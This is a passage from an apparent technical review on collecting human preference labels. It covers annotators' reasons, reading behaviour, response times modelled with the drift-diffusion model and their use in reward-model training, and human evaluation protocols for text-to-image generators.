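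Annotators may also say what they think their employer wants to hear. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, gave six trained annotators at Google a tool that highlighted every occurrence of a word they selected. All six said in written feedback that it was useful, but according to the logs, one had never used it and another had selected 509 words. Gooding and colleagues suggest that annotators may have felt they had to praise the new interface to keep their jobs, though some may have been unfamiliar with it. An annotator who has to justify a label could feel similar pressure to mention accuracy or thoroughness because they are in the guidelines.

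Developers can test whether a stated reason matters by changing the feature it names, much as Nisbett and Wilson did with the extract from the novel. If annotators say they prefer a response because it has a list of steps, developers can rewrite the list as a paragraph and show the pair to new annotators. If the new annotators prefer that response just as often, the list probably was not the main reason. This result applies to the group, and any one annotator may be an exception.

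### Training on reasons

Reasons could also help train a reward model by showing which features of a response mattered. Wang and colleagues tested this with the justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference. They started from the same language model each time and measured the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs in which one response is designated as better.

| What the model learned to produce | RewardBench score |
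|---|---|
| A justification, then the winner | 88.1 |
| Only the name of the winner | 90.0 |
| A score for each response, standard Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| A score for each response, with more weight on strong preferences | 92.7 |

The justifications did not help in this test, possibly because a model learning to write them spends most of its training predicting their wording, and only a few of those words indicate which response won.

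RewardBench may also have exaggerated the difference. The model that wrote justifications trailed most on maths and coding problems, scoring 84.9 against 90.9 for the model that only named the winner. Wang and colleagues later criticised the benchmark because the better and worse answers to its maths problems differ in formatting. A model could get some of these problems right from the formatting alone, and one that has to write about the content first might be less likely to do so.

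Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had much more success, but with reasons written by language models instead of annotators. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, they told a language model which response had won and asked it to explain why. They then trained the chatbot to predict the explanation as well as the preference, using this relationship:

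P(A beats B, and reason) = P(A beats B) × P(reason, given that A beats B)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the reason adds a separate term to the loss:

loss = DPO loss − γ × log P(reason, given that A beats B)

When reasons are added to DPO training, the number γ sets how much weight they get. On the Orca dataset, chatbots with ordinary DPO training beat a version without preference training about 60% of the time after training on 9,000 pairs. Chatbots trained with reasons reached that rate after 3,000 pairs and eventually passed 66%. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so the gains partly depend on which answers it tends to rate highly. On a test of factual questions, the models trained with reasons did only slightly better than those trained without, scoring 35.7% against 34.9% when trained on Orca and 33.1% against 31.5% when trained on UltraFeedback.

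The content of the reasons mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons so that each pair had an irrelevant one, the resulting chatbot won less than 1% of comparisons with a chatbot trained on the original reasons. A chatbot trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10%. These tests show that training on bad reasons makes a chatbot worse, but not that the original reasons led to the preferences.

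The language model saw only the two responses and which one was preferred, not why, so the reasons it gave could introduce new preferences. Just and colleagues noticed that chatbots gave much shorter answers when the reasons mentioned conciseness. With Orca, answers were less than a fifth as long as with ordinary DPO. That may fit the labels, since the preferred responses in Orca were shorter on average than the rejected ones. In UltraFeedback the preferred responses were longer, yet training with reasons still made answers 37% shorter than ordinary DPO did. The reasons may have corrected a bias towards length or overridden a real preference for fuller answers.

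### Explaining before or after choosing

Annotators who have to give reasons before they choose may discover an error in time to act on it. They may also talk themselves into a preference they would not otherwise have, as students in Wilson and Schooler's jam study seem to have done. Reasons given after the choice is final cannot affect that label, though they may be rationalisations.

Explaining a choice may still affect later ones. Wu cites experiments in which people were shown the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and then carried the false preference into later choices. Vogel and colleagues also found changes in later preferences. If an annotator explains a label and then gives the same label when shown the pair again, they may have a stable preference, or may have been persuaded by their own explanation.

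It is often unclear whether the choice or the explanation came first. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference gave their choice and justification together. Even when people explain a choice afterwards, they may expect to have to do so. Johansson and colleagues told participants in advance that they would have to explain some choices, and Wu's participants must soon have realised that they would too. This expectation could lead them to choose whichever option was easier to defend.

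Wu recommends asking annotators to state their criteria before they choose, but did not test this. None of these studies randomly assigned annotators to explain either before or after choosing, and their tasks and participants differ too much for a comparison between studies to settle which order is better.

A direct test of whether giving reasons changes annotators' choices would need three groups to label the same pairs: one that gives no reasons, one that gives reasons before choosing, and one that gives them after its choice is final. Some pairs should contain known errors and others should differ only in style, because explaining first may affect the two kinds differently. If the group that explained afterwards also chose differently from the group that gave no reasons, expecting to explain probably changed its choices.

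## Reading behaviour and response time

A website can record what annotators look at and how long they take without asking them to explain anything. These records can show how much of each response annotators read, whether they went back to check something and how long they hesitated. They usually cover one first-pass judgement, so they cannot show whether the person would later revise the label.

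### How annotators read a pair

The main evidence on preference labels comes from PreferRead, a dataset that de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They took 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset and had three people judge each one. The 300 participants, recruited online, judged ten pairs each. All the text was blurred, and participants moved the mouse over it to reveal it bit by bit. The researchers used the time the mouse spent on a word to estimate how long the participant looked at it.

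In 54% of trials, participants went back to something they had already read. To exclude accidental movements, the researchers counted a visit only if it lasted at least a second.

| Part of the page | Share of trials in which participants re-read it |
|---|---|
| Response they chose | 38.4% |
| Prompt | 26.1% |
| Response they rejected | 25.4% |

Of the participants who re-read anything, 74% returned last to the response they chose. De Langis and colleagues think this was a final check before submitting. Such a check could reveal a fault in the favoured response, but not a strength that participants had missed in the other one. It is also uncertain whether the preference came before the re-reading, since people may come to favour whichever response they read last.

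Participants often decided before reaching the end. They skipped more words in the response they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6), mostly near the end. This saves time when a response is bad from the start, but an annotator could miss an error in the last paragraph. Participants who agreed had read about as much of the text as those who disagreed (58% and 57% of the words), so skipping did not seem to cause disagreement. This does not show that skipping is harmless, because annotators who all miss the same late error will agree.

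Some participants seem to have spent less than a second on the prompt or on one of the two responses. If everyone had visited all three sections, the 46% who re-read nothing would have moved between sections twice and the others at least three times, for an average of at least 2.54. The published average is 2.47, though the researchers may have counted visits differently for the two figures.

Readers can spend a long time on a passage without approving of it. One user asked for flavourings to mix into beef patties, and a response claimed that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. A participant lingered on that phrase but still chose the response.

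The blurred text made the task less natural. In a pilot study, 20 of the 68 people who answered a survey mentioned the mouse-tracking, and seven of them disliked it because it slowed them down. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) left the text visible and used webcams to estimate where people were looking. Their 59 crowdworkers also paid most attention to the early part of a response. They soon reached the end of short responses and went back, but stayed near the beginning of longer ones for more time. Some barely read the response. Mouse movements closely matched gaze only when people had to scroll, so an ordinary mouse log doesn't reliably show how someone read a short response.

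### Agreement and hesitation

Agreement in PreferRead was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. If participants chose each side equally often, two of them would have agreed on about 62.5% of pairs. Their choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time.

De Langis and colleagues then compared the reading behaviour of participants who agreed on a pair with that of participants who disagreed.

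| Behaviour | Participants who agreed | Participants who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | More common | Less common |
| Looping back and forth between the responses | Less common | More common |
| Average moves between sections | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Average reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |

These results look contradictory because looping is a form of re-reading, but a single return may be a check, and repeated returns may be a sign of indecision. The paper defines a loop as going back and forth "at least once" in one place and "at least twice" in another. The stricter definition fits the data better, since participants re-read their chosen response in 38% of trials but looped in only 18%.

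The associations are also weak. The test result for re-reading, based on about 3,000 comparisons between annotators, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. The difference in reading speed is about six seconds over two responses of average length. The tests treat the judgements as independent, but each participant made ten, so the tests may overstate how certain the differences are.

It is also unclear what slow reading means. De Langis and colleagues take longer paths and reading times as signs of uncertainty, and suggest flagging annotators who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) found that people judging whether automatic software repairs were correct also spent longer on the repairs they disagreed about. The researchers took this as a sign of care, since they had expected conscientious people to spend longer on difficult cases.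 The effect was small. Ignoring ties, a disputed repair took longer than an undisputed one about 59% of the time.

Other data show no clear link between response time and agreement. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the time between one label and the next was nearly the same whether all, most or none of the annotators agreed on a tweet. Tweets are short, though, which leaves less room for differences in reading.

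### Why close choices take longer

Slow labels can look worse even if deliberation does no harm, because people take longer when they find two options almost equally good. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, show how this can mislead researchers. They had 25 people make 70 choices about dividing money with someone else. Selfish choices took a median of about 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1 seconds, a difference that researchers could misread as evidence that selfishness is intuitive and generosity needs thought.

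However, participants chose the selfish option 64% of the time, and the experiment included more trials in which they strongly preferred it than trials in which they strongly preferred the generous one. When the researchers compared choices with equally strong preferences, selfish and generous choices took about the same time. Response times also varied with strength of preference in a study where 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum later. Neither choice was significantly faster in the full data, but choosing the immediate payment became faster when the researchers kept only the trials in which it was especially attractive.

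The same mistake is easy to make with preference labels. If most annotators like detailed responses, they will choose a detailed response quickly and a brief one slowly. A developer might conclude that careful thought makes people prefer brevity, when annotators had chosen brief responses only in close comparisons, which take longer to judge.

### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often describe the link between choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person comparing A and B gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold. It starts at zero, and the person chooses A if it reaches +a and B if it reaches −a. On average the total drifts towards the preferred option at a rate v, the strength of the preference. With the noise fixed at one unit:

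P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean time = (a / v) × tanh(av), where tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x))

When v is 0, the mean time is a². The formula for choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which reward models already use, with a score gap of 2av. The formula for time adds a prediction of how long each choice takes on average.

Take a threshold of a = 1 and count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1.

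| | Clear preference (v = 1) | Slight preference (v = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing A | 0.881 | 0.550 |
| Mean choice | 0.762 | 0.0997 |
| Mean time | 0.762 | 0.997 |
| Mean choice divided by mean time | 1 | 0.1 |

The last row equals v/a for any values of v and a. The mean choice, P(A) − P(B), is tanh(av), and dividing it by the mean time cancels the tanh.

Suppose half of a dataset's pairs are clear and half are slight-preference pairs. In this model, slow answers to a given pair favour A exactly as often as quick answers to the same pair. But 37% of the answers to slight-preference pairs take longer than one unit of time, compared with 25% of the answers to clear ones, so the slow answers include a larger share of difficult pairs. Slow answers match the annotator's underlying preference 68% of the time, compared with 73% for quicker answers. Deleting the slow labels would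 make the data look more reliable, but only by removing difficult pairs.

Caution, which the threshold represents, also slows answers, but it makes them more reliable, whereas difficulty makes them less reliable. If the annotator raises the threshold from 1 to 2, the probability of choosing A rises from 88% to 98% for the clear pair, and the mean time rises from 0.76 to 1.93. For the slight preference, the probability rises only from 55% to 60%, while the time roughly quadruples.

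A researcher cannot separate an annotator's caution (a) from their strength of preference (v) using choices alone. An annotator with a = 2 and v = 0.5 picks A as often as one with a = 1 and v = 1, but takes four times as long on average. With enough repeated answers to the same pair, the researcher could estimate the product av from the choices and the ratio v/a from the choices and times, and then calculate a and v.

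A higher threshold helps only if the evidence favours the correct answer. Suppose the cake-pan voter is drawn to the confident wrong answer, so v is −1 for the correct one. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 would reduce the chance of a correct vote from 12% to less than 2%. The voter needs to do something that changes v, such as working out the two areas. The basic model keeps v constant during a decision, so it does not cover people who reverse their view after checking a fact.

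### Training reward models on response times

Response times are most useful where choices are nearly unanimous. With a = 1, people choose A 98.2% of the time when their preference has strength 2 and 99.97% of the time when it has strength 4. It would take a great many votes to tell these two strengths apart, but the mean response times differ clearly, at 0.48 and 0.25.

Most pairs have only one label, however, so a developer cannot calculate a mean choice and a mean time for each. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, get round this in two stages. They train a rough reward model on choices alone and estimate how long each pair should take on average. They then train the final model to minimise the average of:

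(Y − r₀ × (T − t) − r × t)²

Here Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the recorded time, t is the estimated average time, r₀ is the rough model's score gap and r is the final model's score gap. If r₀ and r are both correct, the terms containing t cancel and leave Y − rT. This averages zero because mean choice divided by mean time equals the score gap when a = 1. Errors in t therefore have little effect, whereas a simpler version of the method is very sensitive to them.

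Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple linear reward models, the error of ordinary training grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while the error of their method grows much more slowly. Their method also had lower error in every kind of test they ran, including one with images from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of image preferences. But they simulated all the response times. For the image test, they used an existing scoring model in place of people's preferences and generated both choices and times from the drift-diffusion model, so the times fitted the method's assumptions exactly.

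*ResponseRank* makes the weaker assumption that an annotator's quicker choices tend to reflect stronger preferences than the same annotator's slower ones. If someone makes three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, training favours the largest score gap for the quickest and the smallest for the slowest. A comparison with no others to rank it against gets the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With simulated times, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match a standard reward model.

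The method did poorly with real response times from MultiPref, even though the researchers allowed for differences between annotators and in text length. They suggest that the annotators' other tasks, such as rating the strength of a preference and justifying it, obscured how long each choice took. When the method ranked pairs by how many annotators agreed instead of by response time, it improved a reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 test by 3.0 percentage points.

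A different problem arises when annotators disagree because their preferences differ. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) aim to estimate the average strength of preference in a group of anonymous annotators who might each label only one pair. Suppose 80% of annotators mildly prefer A (v = 0.5) and 20% strongly prefer B (v = −3), all with a threshold of 1. A gets 59% of the votes, although the average strength is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B. Dividing the group's mean choice by its mean response time gives about +0.21, which also wrongly favours A.

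Echenique and colleagues instead weight each vote by its own response time, so that quick votes count for more. They prove that, if the drift-diffusion model holds, the result approaches the true average as votes accumulate. They also assume everyone has the same threshold. If some people are just hastier than others, their haste would look like strong feeling and give them extra influence. Even with perfect measurements, a developer would have to decide whether an intense minority should outweigh a mild majority.

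They tested the method on simulated choices and on real ones from 98 people choosing between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. With 5,000 real choices, the estimate that used response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the group's average preferences, compared with 0.993–0.994 without response times. The gain is small, and comparing two payments involves far less reading than comparing two chatbot responses.

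| Test | Source of the times | Result of using them |
|---|---|---|
| Sawarni and colleagues, including images | Simulated | Lower error than training on choices alone |
| *ResponseRank*, artificial data | Simulated | Matched a standard model with 61–83% of the data |
| *ResponseRank*, MultiPref | Real, from people comparing chatbot responses | Performed poorly |
| Echenique and colleagues, artificial data | Simulated | Error kept falling after the standard method's levelled off |
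| Echenique and colleagues, payments | Real, from people choosing between payments | Slightly closer to the average preference |

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also builds on the drift-diffusion model. It argues that choices alone are not always enough for a model to adapt to a new kind of annotator, and that adding response times solves this. The argument depends on annotators' response times following the drift-diffusion model, which the MultiPref result gives some reason to doubt.

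Detailed reading records may be more useful than total time. Chang and colleagues trained a classifier on behaviour recorded while people read chatbot responses, such as how long they spent on each response and how far they read. It predicted their preferences 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for models given only the text. But the researchers used all 695 comparisons to select the 50 most useful features before testing the classifier on parts of the same data, which probably inflated its accuracy. Some of the recorded behaviour may also have come after people had decided, while they were filling in their ratings.

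### Other reasons for quick and slow answers

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found in *Interrupting the Chain*, a study of disinformation, that quick answers were less accurate than slower ones. Their 504 participants made 2,438 judgements about whether news fragments were true and whether a person or a machine had written them. The researchers divided the judgements at the median response time of 34 seconds.

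| | 34 seconds or less | More than 34 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about whether the news was real or fake | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Correct about who or what wrote it | 47.8% | 56.4% |

The researchers call this a descriptive result, because the same people made several judgements and the comparison does not adjust for differences between them. Careful or knowledgeable people may have taken longer. Tiredness might also contribute. Participants' accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% in their first ten judgements to 60.9% in their 21st to 30th, and they may have sped up as they went on. But participants made fewer than five judgements each on average, so the later figure comes from a small minority of them.

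Loth and colleagues describe the quick judgements as System 1 thinking, but 34 seconds is long enough to deliberate. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* warns about this kind of inference, since the faster of two groups may still be thinking carefully.

Text length accounts for much of the time in many labelling tasks. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (Hui and Berberich, 2017), crowdworkers judged which of two web documents was more relevant to a search. They had to click a button to see the answer options, which let the researchers time reading and answering separately. On average they took 34.17 seconds, of which 1.79 came after the click. People form opinions while they read, as the skipped endings in PreferRead suggest, and many of these workers had probably decided before they clicked. Subtracting the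 reading time would therefore not isolate the time they spent deliberating.

Distraction can lengthen response times and so make a careless answer look like a considered one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two annotators' ratings differed by more than two points in 8.36% of cases. Often, one of them had given several responses the same score very quickly, or had taken more than 1,000 seconds when the average was about 150. The slow annotators may well have been doing something else. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* likewise concludes that long response times are harder to interpret than short ones.

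Skill affects speed too. The tweet annotators in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* took a median of about 20 seconds per label during training and less than 9 seconds by the sixth batch. They may have become more skilled, but they also began to give the same label more times in a row, which could mean they were paying less attention.

Skilled people are not always faster, because they may also be more cautious. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, people with greater working-memory capacity gathered evidence faster, according to the drift-diffusion model, but did not respond faster. The researchers suggest that differences in caution may have hidden the advantage. A developer who chose annotators by speed could therefore miss some of the best ones. To find out whether extra time improves an annotator's labels,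 the developer would have to vary the time allowed, as in the experiments on quick and slow judgements.

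## Quick and careful judgements of generated images

People have to read a chatbot's answer a few words at a time, but they form an impression of a picture almost at once. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon et al., 2019) cites research finding that people need about 150 milliseconds to process an image and about 120 to respond to a face. Viewers can take in colour, light and composition at a glance. They are more likely to miss a wrong number of objects or a malformed hand, because they have to inspect the picture part by part and compare it with the prompt.

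*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows two images generated from a prompt for two boats on a river. The left image is more attractive, but the right one matches the prompt better. Suppose a viewer scores them from 1 to 5 as follows.

| | Left image | Right image |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 5 | 3 |
| Match with the prompt, at a glance | 5 | 5 |
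| Match with the prompt, after counting the boats | 2 | 5 |

At a glance, both images seem to match the prompt, so the viewer prefers the left one. After counting, the choice depends on how much the viewer cares about the match. If the two qualities count equally, the left image averages 3.5 and the right one 4, so the viewer switches. If the match makes up only 20% of the judgement, the left image still wins by 4.4 to 3.4. The images tie at 40%. A viewer can therefore notice a defect and reasonably keep the same label.

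### Timed and unlimited viewing

Zhou and colleagues asked people whether pictures were real photographs or fakes, and compared their answers after brief and unlimited viewing. They tested generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

In the timed version, each image initially appeared for 500 milliseconds, followed by four noise patterns to stop evaluators from processing an afterimage. Evaluators answered "real" or "fake" and immediately learned whether they were right. Correct answers shortened later displays and mistakes lengthened them, within a range of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Each evaluator saw three blocks of 150 images, and the score was the most common display time in each block, averaged over the blocks. A higher score means people needed longer to spot the fakes.

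The procedure was meant to settle at the display time where people are right 75% of the time. The paper gives the steps as 10 milliseconds up and 30 down. If the time went down after every right answer and up after every wrong one, those steps would balance where people are right only 25% of the time, since 0.25 × 30 = 0.75 × 10. The paper may have swapped the two numbers.

In the untimed version, different evaluators judged 50 real and 50 fake images for as long as they liked, and the score was the share they got wrong. Each version used 30 evaluators per generator.

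| Generator and size of the face images | Timed score | Mistakes with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, 64 pixels | 439 ms | 50.7% |
| ProGAN, 64 pixels | 364 ms | 40.3% |
| BEGAN, 64 pixels | about 100 ms | 10.0% |
| WGAN-GP, 64 pixels | about 100 ms | 3.8% |
| StyleGAN, 1,024 pixels, less varied output | 363 ms | 27.6% |
| StyleGAN, 1,024 pixels, more varied output | 241 ms | 19.0% |

Both versions ranked the generators in the same order, except that BEGAN and WGAN-GP tied in the timed version because people spotted the fakes from both at the shortest display time. A developer who only wanted to know which generator was ahead would have learned much the same from either version.

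Unlimited time may have helped more with larger images. ProGAN's faces, 64 pixels wide, and StyleGAN's less varied faces, 1,024 pixels wide, had almost the same timed score, but people with unlimited time made mistakes on 40.3% of the ProGAN set and 27.6% of the StyleGAN set. The larger faces contain much more fine detail for a viewer to examine. The two sets also differed in their photographs, generators and evaluators, so image size is only a possible explanation.

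People with unlimited time did no better than chance at telling StyleGAN's small faces from real ones, yet the timed score suggests that others could recognise the fakes in less than half a second. Practice might explain the difference, since the timed evaluators saw 450 images and got feedback on every answer.

The timed version also cost more, at about $360 per generator compared with $60 for the untimed version, and took each evaluator about an hour instead of ten minutes. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) calls the difficulty of scaling such tests a major drawback. One remedy it describes is to train a model on human judgements and ask a person only when the model is uncertain. An early model of this kind predicted people's realism judgements with 66% accuracy, about as often as people agreed with each other.

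HYPE does not show how often a person would change their judgement of an image if given more time, because nobody judged the same image both quickly and slowly. It also had no prompts, so it could not test whether people overlook the absence of something a prompt asked for, such as a boat.

### Fast and slow crowdworkers

Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, had four groups of crowdworkers rate images from 1 to 5 for how real they looked. Half the images were photographs and half came from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The groups differed in the screening workers had to pass.

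| Screening | Median time per task | Krippendorff's alpha | Average for generated images | Average for photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 12 s | 0.11 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experience and location | 16 s | 0.39 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Experience, location and a skills test | 20 s | 0.37 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| "Master" status on Amazon's platform | 25 s | 0.53 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The fastest group rated photographs about one point higher than generated images, while the slowest group rated them almost two points higher. One would expect this if generated images look convincing at first and their flaws emerge on inspection. But the groups contained different people, and Otani and colleagues suspect that the fastest group was not paying attention. Making those workers spend 25 seconds on each image might not have made them better at the task.

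Workers didn't necessarily spend longer on difficult material. In the main evaluation, which used only "Master" workers, they spent a median of 18 seconds on ordinary captions and 14 seconds on deliberately awkward prompts with long text, rare words and misspellings. Agreement was lower on the awkward prompts, falling from 0.41 to 0.13 for realism and from 0.48 to 0.19 for how well the image matched the text.

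The wording of the question also affected alpha. With general questions and standard labels, alpha was 0.18 for image quality and 0.07 for the match with the text. More specific wording raised these to 0.39 and 0.26. The image quality figure may have risen partly because people were judging something different, since the general question asked about overall quality and the specific one asked whether the image looked real or AI-generated.

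Earlier researchers rarely published enough detail to check such effects. Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, and 20 of them included human evaluation. Only four of the 20 reported the number of ratings per image, and none reported annotator agreement. Many used fewer than 100 images per model, although Otani and colleagues found that a stable ranking of competing models needed more than 500.

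### Inspecting images before ranking them

Developers can make annotators look for defects before they state a preference. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) divided the work into three stages. Annotators first categorised the prompt and marked any problems with it. They then took each image in turn, ticked boxes for defects such as malformed bodies or blur, and gave it separate scores out of seven for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality. Finally, they ranked the four to nine images for that prompt by dragging them into five slots, with at most two images in a slot.

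The most common defects found in the checks were body problems, with an average frequency of 21.14%, followed by objects wrongly repeated in the image, at 3.16%. Annotators also had instructions for resolving some conflicts. If one image matched the prompt better but was more toxic, for example, they had to rank the less toxic one higher. Rankings made under such a rule partly reflect the developer's priorities.

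Two annotators agreed on 65.3% of comparisons, and two of the researchers on 71.2%. Oddly, in the same table, annotators matched the majority choice of their fellow annotators only 53.9% of the time, although people normally agree with a majority more often than with one another.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, collected overall rankings without asking annotators to inspect each image separately. They told annotators that an image's attractiveness and its match with the prompt could conflict. In the training data, one person ranked each group of four images, which gave six comparisons per group and 645,090 in total. In the test data, ten people ranked each group, so agreement between annotators could be measured.

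Agreement ranged from 61.6% to 93.1% and was higher when one image came from a much better model than the other. It was 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, a weaker model, and 65.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 2.0. The 65.2% figure is the better comparison for ImageReward, whose training images came mainly from versions of Stable Diffusion. On similar material, staged inspection and a single overall ranking produced about the same agreement. However, the projects used different prompts and annotators, which could hide a real benefit of inspection. Better-informed annotators might also disagree more because they had noticed different defects.

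Wu and colleagues did ask for reasons in one situation, when applicants often disagreed with the quality checkers in a trial. These applicants could still get the job if they explained their decisions adequately. This kept some people with unusual tastes, but it may also have favoured those who were good at defending a choice.

It is easier to collect choices from anonymous users of public websites and chat channels than to hire annotators, but Wu and colleagues point out that it is harder to check the quality of these choices or find biases in them. In Pick-a-Pic, which comes from a web application, the 4.7% of distinct prompts that appear more than 50 times account for 34.9% of the entries. However carefully people chose, a model trained on this data learns disproportionately from those prompts.

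For the dataset behind the boat example, Zhang and colleagues instead had three people judge each of 918,315 pairs separately on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality. Such scores would show that the left boat image looked better but was less accurate, which a single preference would hide. Quality inspectors reviewed 20% of the data, and pairs where they differed significantly from the annotators went back for relabelling.

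Spending longer on each choice doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024) asked annotators to imagine picking pictures for a presentation and to choose between two sets of eight images. Each choice took 106 seconds on average. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.57 for short captions and 0.58 for long descriptions, but only 0.33 for prompts that people had typed into a real image generator. The researchers suggest that people writing real prompts more often ask for a mood or style, which annotators judge differently even after a long look.

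### When the procedure changes the winner

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, tested whether the way of checking an image affects which model comes out ahead. They collected about 108,000 judgements of how well images from four models matched their prompts. Annotators used one of three methods for single images:

- give the whole image a rating on one scale;
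- go through the prompt word by word and mark what the image shows;
- answer a list of questions generated from the prompt, such as whether there is a dog and whether it is red.

In a fourth method, annotators compared two images side by side. The table gives average scores from the first three, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, for about 1,000 prompts from existing datasets.

| Model | Single scale | Word by word | Questions |
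|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranks above Imagen on the single scale and in the word-by-word check, but falls from second place to last when annotators answer questions. SDXL has the highest average with every method, though significance tests showed little difference between it and Muse.

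The word-by-word check demands close inspection, as the questions do, but it gave the same result as the single scale. This makes it less likely that the questions exposed defects in Stable Diffusion 1.5 that a quick overall rating had missed. The single-scale ratings of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were also unusually unreliable, with an alpha of 0.36, compared with 0.64 to 0.78 for the other models. Wiles and colleagues think the model's lower image quality made it harder for annotators to agree.

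Detailed questions can introduce errors. In one case the prompt specified a scene without cars, but the generated question was whether there were cars. All four models got full marks in the word-by-word check and between 0.87 and 1 on the single scale, but they scored 0.5 to 0.67 on the questions. An annotator who answered that question truthfully would have marked down a correct image.

Which model ranked first depended more on the prompts than on the method. On a second set of about 1,000 prompts, written to test particular skills such as counting and rendering text, Muse had the highest average and Stable Diffusion 1.5 the lowest with all three methods.

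Agreement was generally higher with the two detailed methods than with side-by-side comparison, where alpha averaged 0.45 on the first set of prompts and 0.49 on the second. Even after Wiles and colleagues removed the prompts that annotators found hard to judge, scores from the single-image methods predicted the side-by-side winner only about 70% of the time. Two procedures can therefore rank the models alike but produce different winners for many of the individual pairs that a reward model learns from.

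### Expert choices and ratings

Side-by-side comparison did better in a study of beauty. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities and could declare a tie.

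The experts agreed more with one another when their rankings came from comparisons than when they came from ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the items identically and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The difference was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, and smallest for colour.

This is partly because experts used the rating scale differently, even though they had all seen reference paintings for each level. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores at the extremes, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Two experts with the same taste can still give different scores, whereas in a comparison they only choose which painting is better.

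The comparisons also took far more time, about 108 hours in total versus about 7 for the ratings. Each expert rated a painting once but then saw it in about 24 comparisons. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues worked out which painting in each pair was rated better and measured agreement on those choices. Fleiss' kappa was 0.306, still below the 0.373 for direct comparisons of the same pairs. But the experts always rated first, so they knew the paintings better when they compared them, and some of the improvement may come from seeing them again.

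The study also measured self-consistency by having each expert judge 30 pairs twice, with at least ten other pairs in between. Experts gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. This is higher than the 68% for chatbot responses after three days, but the two judgements could be as little as four minutes apart, so experts may have remembered their answers. The paintings were also not AI-generated, and specialists from fine-arts academies probably have more settled views on them than crowdworkers have on generated images.

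### A defect noticed late or a change of taste

In the boat example, the viewer who weighted both qualities equally switched after discovering that the left image did not match the prompt. A viewer might also switch because their priorities changed, without discovering anything new about the images. Suppose a viewer counts the boats on Monday, gives the match only 20% of the weight and chooses the left image. On Thursday, perhaps after a day of working with images that didn't match their prompts, the same viewer scores each image the same as before but gives the match 50% of the weight and chooses the right one.

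The two switches look identical in a record of preferences. Asking for separate scores each time would help, but the viewer's overall impression can influence those scores, as it did when students who disliked a teacher's manner also disliked his accent. A question with a checkable answer, such as how many boats the image shows, is safer. If the viewer gives the wrong number after the first choice and the right number after the second, the defect probably went unnoticed at first. If both counts are right, the change is more likely to reflect taste or chance. The developer has to ask for the first count after the first choice is final, because otherwise the question would make the viewer inspect the image.

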